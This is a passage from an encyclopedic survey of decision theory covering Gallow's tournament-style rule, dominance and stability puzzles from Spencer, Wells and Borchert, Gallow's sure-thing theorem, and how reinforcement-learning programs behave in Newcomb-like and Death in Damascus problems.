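Gallow's solution comes from voting theory, where the same difficulty arises when one majority prefers P to Q, another Q to R, and a third R to P. Nicolaus Tideman's election method starts with the largest majority. Gallow likewise lists the preferences by margin, largest first, and works down the list, striking out any preference that would complete a cycle with those above it. The agent keeps the preferences for P over Q and Q over R, drops the one for R over P, and takes P. If margins are tied, the agent may take any option that comes out on top under at least one suitable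 way of breaking the ties. Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022) also builds a general rule from comparisons between pairs of options.

Gallow proves that adding a copy of an existing option, such as another road to Aleppo, never changes whether the rule permits the other options. An option that beats every rival in pairwise comparison always ranks first. The rule also handles two earlier problem cases. In the example where A and B were worth 10 and only C, worth 1, was ratifiable, both A and B beat C by 8. In Ahmed's case of the coin for sale, buying the coin beats going to either city by 0.38.

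### Dominance and stable access

Gallow's rule gives these results, but it sometimes favors a dominated option, as in a case that Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019). It does not do so in Rabinowicz's example against Weirich, where X yielded 1 less than Y whatever the predictor foresaw. There the margins form no circle, and the rule selects Y.

An agent points to a white box or a black box and gets what is inside. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expected the agent not to point to. She is never wrong about people who point with the left hand, but is right half the time about people who point with the right. Pointing with the right hand costs $1. Whatever she predicted, pointing to a given box with the left hand brings $1 more than pointing to it with the right. But people who use the left hand get nothing, while people who use the right get $49 on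 average.

Spencer and Wells concluded that dominance is not a sound principle of choice, and Gallow agrees. On Gallow's rule, using the right hand on the black box beats using the left hand on the white box by 98, while using the left hand on black beats using the right hand on black by only 2. These margins and the matching ones for the white box form a cycle, so the rule discards the smaller margins and the agent uses the right hand. Gallow grants that being dominated always counts against an option, but here every option has a rival that the agent has a reason to prefer. Gallow compares this to being allowed to name any whole number of days to spend in heaven, where a higher number is always better but one still has to pick a number.

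If dominance is false, a two-boxer needs another argument. Spencer and Wells proposed one based on whether the agent can identify the option that is in fact best. In Newcomb's problem, she knows that this option is taking both boxes, and she still knows it after choosing it. With the black and white boxes, she never has such stable knowledge. If she points to black with her left hand, she learns that the money is in the white box. So Spencer and Wells can recommend taking both boxes in the first case and using the right hand in the second.

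Spencer's *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (2021) developed a similar idea into a general theory, and *Newcomb, Frustrated* (Borchert and Spencer, 2024) summarises it. The theory starts with states that describe the whole history of the world up to the moment of choice, including any prediction. An option passes if it has the highest expected utility over these states both on the agent's current beliefs and on the supposition that she takes it. If no option passes, one removes the most recent stretch of history from the states and repeats the test. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes passes the first time. With the two coloured boxes, no option passes until the prediction has been removed from the states, and the calculation then gives the same values as V.

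### Forbidding what the agent knows to be best

In 2023, Spencer raised a further objection to graded ratifiability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection is that the rule sometimes forbids an option the agent is going to take, even though, given the information that taking it provides, the option has better prospects than any alternative.

In the Nice Demon, for example, suppose that the demon is never wrong and that the agent is taking the small prize. She then knows that the large prize would have brought her nothing. But the small prize scores 1 and the large one 2, so her choice is irrational by the graded rule, even though she knows it will turn out better. Critics of causal decision theory make a related complaint about that theory, that it lets people do what they know will turn out worse.

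Gallow's discussion of the cake case contains a possible answer. Suppose an agent is more than 80% confident that she will go to Aleppo, so U favors Aleppo. If she forms the intention to go to Damascus, as Joyce himself allows a deliberating agent to do, she gains evidence that she will go there, and U then favors Damascus. Gallow argues that if she may form the intention now, and may go to Damascus after forming it, then going to Damascus must be permissible from the start.

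That is a good argument that causal decision theory is wrong to forbid the better equilibrium, but it does not show that the worse one is irrational for someone already in it. Someone convinced by both Gallow and Spencer could hold that taking either prize is permissible in the Nice Demon case, but the graded rule permits taking only the large one.

### Doubling the money

Borchert and Spencer ask whether any theory can satisfy people who want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and to play it safe in self-frustrating cases. They start with another example from Spencer and Wells. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a predictor foresaw the agent taking one of the boxes, the other holds $100. If it foresaw the envelope, each box holds $50. Many people think the agent should take the envelope. As with Ahmed's coin, causal decision theory never recommends it,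 because U(A) and U(B) add up to 100, so at least one of them is always greater than the envelope's 40.

If the predictor is never wrong, the envelope scores 40 − 50, or −10, against either box, and each box scores 0 − 40, or −40, against the envelope. The graded rule therefore recommends the envelope, as intended.

If the money in the boxes is doubled and the envelope still holds $40, a box the agent takes is still empty, but each box holds $100 if she takes the envelope. The envelope then scores −60 and a box scores −40, so under Gallow's rule she should take a box, which leaves her with nothing. The rule favors the envelope only if the boxes are worth less than $160 in total. This is odd, because the extra money is always in a box she did not take. Gallow's rule depends on the size of the possible mistakes, which is also why Mary should refrain from shooting under it, so it would be hard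 to remove one result and keep the other.

Borchert and Spencer make the result look worse by letting the agent choose between taking $40 in an envelope at once and entering a room that contains the two boxes and the same envelope. Since she could still take the envelope inside, learning that she will enter should not be bad news. But if she follows Gallow's rule, it is bad news, because she will take a box and get nothing. The argument draws on Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* (2022), which used the Guaranteed Principle, a principle about rational preference, against causal decision theory itself.

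Finally, Borchert and Spencer combine the doubled boxes with a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent may now pay $20 for the envelope instead of taking it for free. A second perfect predictor added $40 to the envelope and to each box if it predicted that she would pay.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted taking the envelope | Predicted paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
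| Take B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay for the envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Paying for the envelope, like taking one box in Newcomb's problem, is good news, but it costs $20 whatever the predictors predicted. Taking a box is self-frustrating. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and plays it safe in the other case should presumably take the envelope without paying.

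No standard theory recommends the free envelope. V is highest for paying, at 60, and U is always highest for one of the boxes. A weighted average of V and U never favors the envelope either. Paying scores 20 more than the envelope on V and 20 less on U, so its average is higher whenever V has more than half the weight. Otherwise one of the boxes has the highest average, because it scores at least 60 more than the envelope on U and only 40 less on V. Gallow's rule recommends a box. Spencer's 2021 theory recommends paying, because no option passes its test until both predictions have been removed from the states, so Spencer's argument here also counts against his own theory.

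Spencer's theory can also change its recommendation when every amount in the table stays the same. Suppose that the first predictor alone determines what is in the envelope and the second alone determines what is in the boxes. The theory now recommends taking the envelope for free, since one can drop the prediction about the boxes and keep the prediction about the envelope. It is hard to see why this change in what each predictor determines should matter to the agent.

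The argument is a problem for people who have the intuition that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but neither of the frustrating boxes, including most of the people who have designed new theories. It is not a problem for one-boxers, or for causal decision theorists who would take one of the frustrating boxes.

### Gallow's theorem

Gallow's 2024 paper, *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, proves a more general result that also applies to Gallow's own rule. The result concerns a principle that goes back to Savage. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that the world will end tonight. If it does end, no money will change hands, so taking the bet and refusing it are equally rational on that supposition. The agent can then ignore that possibility and ask only whether the bet is worth taking if the world survives. In general, let E be something the choice does not influence,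 and suppose options A and B are equally rational if E is false. Then A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B on the supposition that E is true.

Gallow shows that no stable theory satisfies this principle together with two further assumptions.

One of Gallow's assumptions is a very weak dominance principle, which says that an option is irrational if every alternative uniformly dominates it. One option uniformly dominates another if its worst possible outcome is better than the other's best. Evidential decision theorists can accept this principle. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes does not uniformly dominate taking one, because taking both might bring £1,000 and taking one might bring £1 million.

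The other is risk neutrality. Some people are indifferent between $50 and an even chance of $100. For them, a theory should give the same advice if we replace each uncertain prospect with a known amount equal to its expected value. Gallow assumes only that a theory should treat such people consistently, not that everyone should be risk neutral.

A variant of the Damascus case shows how the proof works. Suppose there is a 10% chance, whatever the man does, that Death will stay at home tonight while a plague kills everyone in Damascus. Otherwise Death, whose predictions are never wrong, will go to the city where he predicted the man would be.

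1. If there is a plague, the man survives in Aleppo and dies in Damascus. Aleppo uniformly dominates Damascus, so it is more rational on that supposition.
2. If there is no plague, the two cities are perfectly symmetrical. A stable theory has no act probabilities to tell them apart, so it must rank them equally.
3. By the sure-thing principle, Aleppo is more rational overall.
4. For a risk-neutral man, a stable theory's ranking can depend only on the conditional causal expected utilities:

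| | Given that he goes to Aleppo | Given that he stays in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0.1 | 1 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0.9 | 0 |

5. The sure-thing principle also implies that one may add the same number to every entry in a column, or multiply every entry by the same positive number, without changing the ranking. To see why, imagine an extra state that is possible only if he goes to Aleppo, and in which both cities are worth the same. The principle tells him to ignore that state, but including it shifts the entries in the first column and brings them closer together.
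6. Subtract 0.1 from each entry in the first column and divide by 0.8. The column becomes 0 and 1, and the table is now exactly the one for the case without a plague. By step 2, the cities are equally rational, which contradicts step 3.

Stable theories fail at different steps of this argument. One simple stable theory permits any option that has a positive probability at some equilibrium. It permits both cities despite the plague, so it rejects step 3. The graded rule recommends Aleppo, which it scores at −0.8 against −1 for Damascus. This is consistent with step 3, but the rule rejects step 5. Suppose that there is no plague, and that 20% of people who go to Aleppo were born immune to Death, while nobody who stays in Damascus was. The graded rule gives the same scores as before, and V also favors Aleppo, by 0.2 to 0. But the sure-thing principle implies that the man should be indifferent,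 because if he is immune, it does not matter where he goes, and if he isn't, the cities are symmetrical.

Causal decision theory does not have this problem, because its verdicts can vary with p. At p = 0.5, the cities tie supposing there is no plague. With the plague included, U is 0.55 for Aleppo and 0.45 for Damascus, as the principle requires.

### Three Doors

Gallow shows that stable theories also violate a weaker principle, which applies only when A and B lead to exactly the same outcome if E is false. The proof uses a stronger assumption about dominance, namely that an option that every alternative uniformly dominates is both irrational and ignorable, meaning that removing it would never make a rational choice irrational.

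Gallow's example Three Doors illustrates the assumption. Door P is certain to pay $100, and door X is certain to lose $100. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would choose X, and nothing otherwise. For some reason, the agent is nearly certain that she will choose X. Causal decision theory then recommends Q, because Q probably contains a dollar more than P. If X were not available, she would know that Q was empty and would take P. Gallow thinks anyone who wants stability should find the same reasoning for P compelling when X is available, because X is out of the question and Q is empty for anyone who doesn't choose X.

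The second proof uses three options, each of which pays 1 in its own state and 0 in the other two.

| Probability of | Given A | Given B | Given C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's state | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| B's state | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| C's state | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

The three options form a cycle in which each is related to the next in the same way, so a consistent ranking must make all three equal. In C's state, A and B are both worth 0, so by the weaker principle they should remain equal on the supposition that C's state does not obtain. On that supposition, C is worth 0 whatever the agent does, and every alternative uniformly dominates it, so she may ignore it. If she takes A, A is worth 2/5 and B is worth 3/5. If she takes B, A is worth 1/3 and B is worth 2/3. B is worth more than half and A less than half in both cases, so B must be more rational than A, not equal to it.

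Causal decision theorists can keep the sure-thing principle by giving up stability and the claim that bad options are always ignorable. Gallow instead gives up the sure-thing principle, as evidential decision theorists must. Barnett accepts circular preferences, so his theory is not stable by Gallow's definition. Spencer's 2021 theory may not count as stable either, although Gallow lists it among the stable ones. As Borchert and Spencer state it, an option is permissible only if it is best on the agent's current beliefs, which depend on her act probabilities. In the Nice Demon case, this permits an agent to take the small prize if she is 90% confident that she will take it, but not if she is 90% confident that she will take the large one.

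Giving up the sure-thing principle is a serious loss for causalists, since much of the appeal of taking both boxes comes from reasoning state by state. Gallow's rule still allows that reasoning in Newcomb's problem. But someone who rejects state-by-state reasoning in the case of the immune travellers, because going to Aleppo is good news about immunity, is close to accepting an evidential argument. The rule was supposed to ignore news about the agent's circumstances, but some of that news still affects its recommendations, because being immune reduces how much the man can lose by choosing wrongly.

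### Defending the unstable theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Joyce, Armendt, Adam Bales (2020), Timothy Luke Williamson (2021), and Lauro and Huttegger among the defenders of causal decision theory against the charge of instability. Williamson's paper, *Causal Decision Theory Is Safe From Psychopaths*, takes its title from Egan's psychopath button case. Lauro and Huttegger's idea of structural instability suggests one defence, that critics cannot use a structurally unstable case to show that a theory gives the wrong answer. This doesn't help with the original Damascus case, where small changes to a gradual rule still leave the man with a resting point near 0.5.

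Solomon replies to Spencer and Wells that causal decision theory rejects the safe option only if one also assumes that the agent is neutral about risk. The envelope holds $40 and the boxes hold $100 between them. An agent who is evenly divided between the boxes values each at $50 if she is risk-neutral, but at 0.5² × 100, or $25, on the risk-averse formula applied earlier to Mary. The risk-averse agent therefore prefers the envelope. As she becomes more confident that she will take it, the boxes look better to her, because she thinks it more likely that each holds $50. She settles at about 77% confidence that she will take the envelope.

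Solomon argues that causal decision theorists can either accept risk aversion and take the envelope, or hold that risk aversion is irrational and also reject the intuition that favors the envelope. This reply explains why someone might want the envelope without thinking about predictors at all. It doesn't fully satisfy the critics, who think the agent should take the envelope because anyone who takes a box finds it empty. They would say the same of a person who enjoyed taking risks.

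### Whether such cases could happen

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem because they have not described it concretely enough. With the usual prizes, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal argues that a predictor could achieve useful accuracy by applying ordinary statistical patterns to an examination of the participants and facts about their past. He thinks one should clearly take both boxes in that setting.

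Neal also requires that nothing the participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. This is close to the assumption of fixed conditional probabilities used in all the calculations for the man in Damascus. If Neal is right that a realistic predictor could meet this condition, mild cases of instability should be possible too. In the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, the better city changes with p for any accuracy above 50%. If the ride reduces utility by 0.1, the better city still changes with p for any accuracy above 55%.

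Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may always be. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated participant would be conscious and could not tell that she was a simulation. A participant would then have to consider that she might be the simulation, whose choice determines the prediction. Neal concludes that even causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box. The same reasoning would affect Borchert's and Spencer's cases with perfect predictors, because the agent could no longer treat the contents of the boxes as beyond her influence.

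Neal discusses "Newcomb insurance", Ahmed's variant of Newcomb's problem in which the participant makes more than one decision. He argues that, unlike the standard problem, this variant cannot occur without fantastic means such as simulated thought. With simulation, causal decision theory may give unstable advice, but Neal holds that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision.

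## Learning programs that sometimes try inferior options, 2017 to 2026

Anyone who has a computer program's code can predict its choice by running a copy, or by reading off the odds with which it will choose each option. Many programs are designed to sometimes choose options they rate as inferior. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, so it learns little about an action it never takes. Programmers therefore make it try lower-rated actions now and then, which is called exploration. Skyrms's ratifiability lemma gave unratifiable options a probability of zero, but only for an agent certain to maximise. A program that explores is not certain to maximise, so every option keeps some probability.

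*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such programs learn when their surroundings respond to the probabilities with which they choose each option. Its motivating example is a self-driving car. If the car chose at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and nobody else on the road knew which, the careful days would probably go better. But once people know that these cars nearly always drive carefully, they cut in front of them, which makes careful driving slower and reduces its safety benefit.

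### What the program's averages measure

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. In the simplest problems, the same situation recurs, and the program keeps a running estimate of each action's average reward.

Suppose a program faces the Damascus problem repeatedly and goes to Aleppo with probability p. Before each trial, Death reads the policy but cannot foresee the random draw that picks the city. If Death's book lists Aleppo with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, the average reward from going to each city equals the man's causal expected utility for that city, with p in place of his own probability that he will go to Aleppo.

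The match depends on what Death predicts. If the book were 90% accurate about where the program went, including on exploratory trips, each city would average 0.1 under any policy, and the program would estimate V. Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem with this kind of predictor is an ordinary learning problem. If the predictor is accurate enough, the program learns to take one box. The same learning rule can therefore lead to taking one box or both, depending on what the predictor can foresee.

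### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest average reward for a program following that policy. A policy of always doing A meets this condition exactly when A is a ratifiable option. A mixed policy meets it when its actions tie for the highest average reward, as at p = 0.5 in Damascus.

Their main theorem is that if the program's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable one. They assume that the estimates become accurate once the policy settles, and that the program takes a top-rated action with a probability that approaches 1. If the policy settled while the program kept choosing an inferior action with a probability that didn't shrink to 0, the rewards would settle too, the estimates would come to reflect the difference, and the program would drop that action except when exploring. A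 dropped action can't be better either, as long as exploration never stops. A program that explores on trial t with probability 1/t meets both requirements, because it explores ever more rarely but never stops.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if the predictor foresaw it and 0 otherwise, and taking both boxes pays 5 more in either case. The chance that the predictor foresees one-boxing equals the program's own probability of one-boxing. Always taking one box earns 10 per trial and always taking both earns 5, but only always taking both is ratifiable, so the program cannot settle on the best policy. A program that stopped exploring might settle on it, because the theorem then requires only that the actions it keeps taking be equally good, and any policy that sticks to a single action meets that requirement.

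Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions between situations change continuously with the policy. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. If Death went to whichever city the program was more likely to choose, and to Aleppo when the odds were even, Damascus would be the better choice whenever p was at least 0.5, and Aleppo whenever it was lower. A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. In a game where two copies of a policy each earn 2 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second and 0 if they choose differently, the three ratifiable policies earn 2, 1 and 2/3 on average.

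### Why a sharp switch cycles

A common way to explore is to take the top-rated action on most trials and another action on a small fixed share of them. Suppose the share is 10%, and the program keeps one policy for a long block of trials, then moves each estimate halfway to the average reward in that block.

| Block | Estimate for Aleppo | Estimate for Damascus | p | Reward in Aleppo | Reward in Damascus |
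|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Even a slight lead in one city's estimated reward sends p to 0.9 or 0.1, where the less likely city is the better choice. The rewards are equal only at p = 0.5, which this rule never produces. Smaller updates would bring the estimates closer together, but p would still jump between 0.9 and 0.1. Over many blocks the program visits each city about equally often, but Death responds to its policy on each trial, which always favors one city. The program therefore survives only 24% of the time, whereas it would survive half the time if it chose each city with equal probability on every trial.

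Other programs let the probabilities vary smoothly with the estimates. A "softmax" rule makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(estimate/temperature), so a high temperature gives nearly even odds and a low one gives a nearly sharp switch. At a temperature of 0.5, the program in the table would go from p = 0.550 to 0.505 and then 0.501. At 0.1, each small lead for one city would become a lead for the other about one and a half times as large. Skyrms's model overshoots in the same way, except that the program learns the reversal from its rewards instead of calculating it.

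### Simulations

Bell and colleagues tested softmax programs on a lopsided Damascus problem, in which escaping Death pays 10 and meeting him pays 5 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which earns about 6.7 per trial. The temperature on trial n was n^−α, so a larger α means faster cooling. They counted a run as successful if the program's estimate of Aleppo's value was at least 5.5 after 5,000 trials. They did 20,000 runs for most values of α and 510,000 for each value between 0.5 and 0.55. Programs that cooled slowly enough converged reliably. The plot of success rate against α has a kink at α = 0.5, which they consider real but do not explain.

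Gradually lowering a softmax program's temperature, so that it tries inferior options less often, does not always make it settle on a policy. In the three-action "Repellor Problem", the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. Near that policy, an action's reward rises the more often the program takes it, so a slight preference for one action grows. But if the program always took one action, another would yield a higher reward. There is a proof that, in this problem, a softmax program whose temperature falls to zero almost surely never settles.

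Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the program. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs with a softmax rule and five with 1% exploration, the programs kept shifting between moves. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the programs never converge. Failing to converge does little harm here, because the only ratifiable policy, playing each move with equal probability, averages −3 per round, the lowest of any policy. A program that always played rock would draw every round and score 0.

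The share of trials spent on each action may settle even if the policy does not. Bell and colleagues prove that, in problems with one recurring situation, if a program switches sharply between actions and explores less and less, the actions that keep a lasting share of trials must be equally good when the program always takes them. Asymmetric Damascus problems can fail this condition. If the predictor is 90% accurate and the ride costs 0.1, always going to Aleppo earns 0 and always staying earns 0.1. A program that rated each city by its average reward over all past trials, and explored on 1% of them, would go to Aleppo about 7% of the time. That share would shrink towards zero with the exploration rate, although the ratifiable policy goes there 43.75% of the time.

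### Gradual learning without continuity

Recent work on "performative prediction", in which forecasts influence what they forecast, gives stronger guarantees for gradual learning. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a forecast between 0 and 1 whose target is 0 if the forecast is above one-half and 1 otherwise. A program that always adopts the best forecast for its latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

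Farina and Perdomo show that a large class of algorithms avoids this trouble, no matter how abruptly the data respond to the model. These algorithms have "no regret", meaning that in the long run their average loss is no higher than that of the best single model on the same data. They prove that picking at random among the models such an algorithm has produced gives a stable mixture, meaning that no single alternative would have done better on the data the mixture generates.

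The same reasoning applies to the 90% Damascus problem. For any series of entries in the book, the survival rates of always going and always staying add up to 1, so one of them is at least 0.5, and a program without regret must survive about half the time. A program that goes with probability p survives with probability 0.1 + 1.6p(1 − p), which reaches 0.5 only at p = 0.5, so it must keep p near 0.5 nearly all the time. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one on the same predictions, so a program without regret must take both almost every time.

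Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, found that this guarantee weakens when a program acts in several steps. Suppose a program must survive two steps, each with the same two actions. In one version of the environment, action 1 is safe and action 2 is fatal half the time; in the other, the risks are reversed. The program always faces the version that its policy handles worse. If it chooses about evenly between the actions and faces each version half the time, it survives with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. Always taking action 1 at one step wouldn't change this average, but always taking it at both would raise it to (1 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.63. Mandal proves that gradual learning can remove the gains from small changes of policy in any environment, but that in problems like this one no mixture of policies removes the gains from larger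 changes.

### Comparing actions and comparing policies

These theorems establish where certain programs end up, but not that it is rational to end up there. A program that rates actions compares them while holding its policy, and therefore the prediction, fixed. Causal decision theory makes the same comparison. Because the programmer has built that comparison in, the program's learning to take both boxes gives the theory no independent support.

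The program's poor earnings are not good evidence against causal decision theory either. On every trial, the predictor reads a policy that is already in place, so the policy causes the prediction. A causal decision theorist who could set the policy beforehand would therefore make the program take one box. But in the usual Newcomb's problem, the prediction has already been made when the agent first considers what to do.

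A program can also learn by comparing policies. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a policy that takes one box with probability q earns 5 + 5q on average. Trying q = 0.50 and then q = 0.51 would show average earnings rising from 7.50 to 7.55, even though taking both boxes is better by 5 under each policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) uses comparisons of this sort. Chen and Huang note that a stable policy can fall short of the best one by a fixed amount, and prove that their algorithm approaches the best policy. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy and that the bonus for randomising be large relative to that response.

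*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes another program that scores whole policies. In Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one, the program takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%. The paper reports that it also behaves optimally in Death in Damascus. Because the program is given the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, these tests involve no learning and show only that a program that ranks policies by their earnings selects the one that earns most.

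A different design makes the program treat its own action as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can reason that a similar agent will probably act as it does, and so cooperate with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Here too, the behavior follows from how the designers chose to have the agent compare its options.

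Training may also affect a program's answers about decision theory. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a test with 1,000 samples found that the Chinese language model Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after reinforcement learning in such dilemmas. This is evidence about the effects of training, but a change in either direction would not be a reason to accept or reject the theory.

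### Demski's argument about mixed strategies

Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, used exploration to argue that U and V should agree for an agent that knows itself well enough. The argument, set out in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, moves the test of ratifiability from single actions to mixed strategies, which are policies for a single choice. It has four assumptions:

1. The agent gives more than a minimal probability only to actions that are best by its own standard, whether U or V.
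2. It gives every action at least that minimal probability, so that V is defined for all of them.
3. When it evaluates its actions, it already knows which mixed strategy it is selecting.
4. Nothing influences the action except the choice of mixed strategy.

Under the last two assumptions, the agent learns nothing more from its action about earlier events, such as a prediction. Conditioning on an action then gives the same expected utility as calculating what the action would cause, so V equals U. The same mixed strategies are therefore consistent under either theory.

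Demski recognises this as a version of the argument from self-knowledge that Eells defended, except that the agent needs to know only its probability of choosing each action, not every belief and desire behind those probabilities. The agent already understands the problem, so it explores only to keep V defined, not to learn. U is defined even without exploration. Demski also gives a version without forced exploration, in which the agent is slightly unsure of its own probabilities. The action is then weak evidence about earlier events, and the gap between U and V shrinks as the agent's uncertainty shrinks.

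In the Death in Damascus problem, the theorem applies to a man who knows he has settled on even odds between Aleppo and Damascus, if Death can foresee the odds but not the outcome, as with Harper's coin toss. The man then learns nothing about what is in Death's book from finding himself on the road to Aleppo. But in the original story the book predicts where he actually goes, so setting out is strong evidence of where Death will be, and an agent that considers only its odds appears to ignore this evidence.

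Demski anticipated the worry and answered it much as Joyce would, by treating the decision as the settled state of belief and the action as what follows. This explains how the decision can be stable, but the action is still just as informative. If the book correctly predicts the outcome of the man's randomising, assumption 4 is false and the theorem does not apply. The two theories can then disagree, as they do in Ahmed's case of the coin for sale.

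Demski also came to have doubts. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), he calls assumption 4 the hardest to accept. According to a note added to the earlier post, he had become much less optimistic because the framework cannot represent the blackmail letter that depends on both the termites and the homeowner's response. Paying clearly seems to have no effect on the termites in that case, but Demski could not say how an agent would learn this by experimenting with its own actions.
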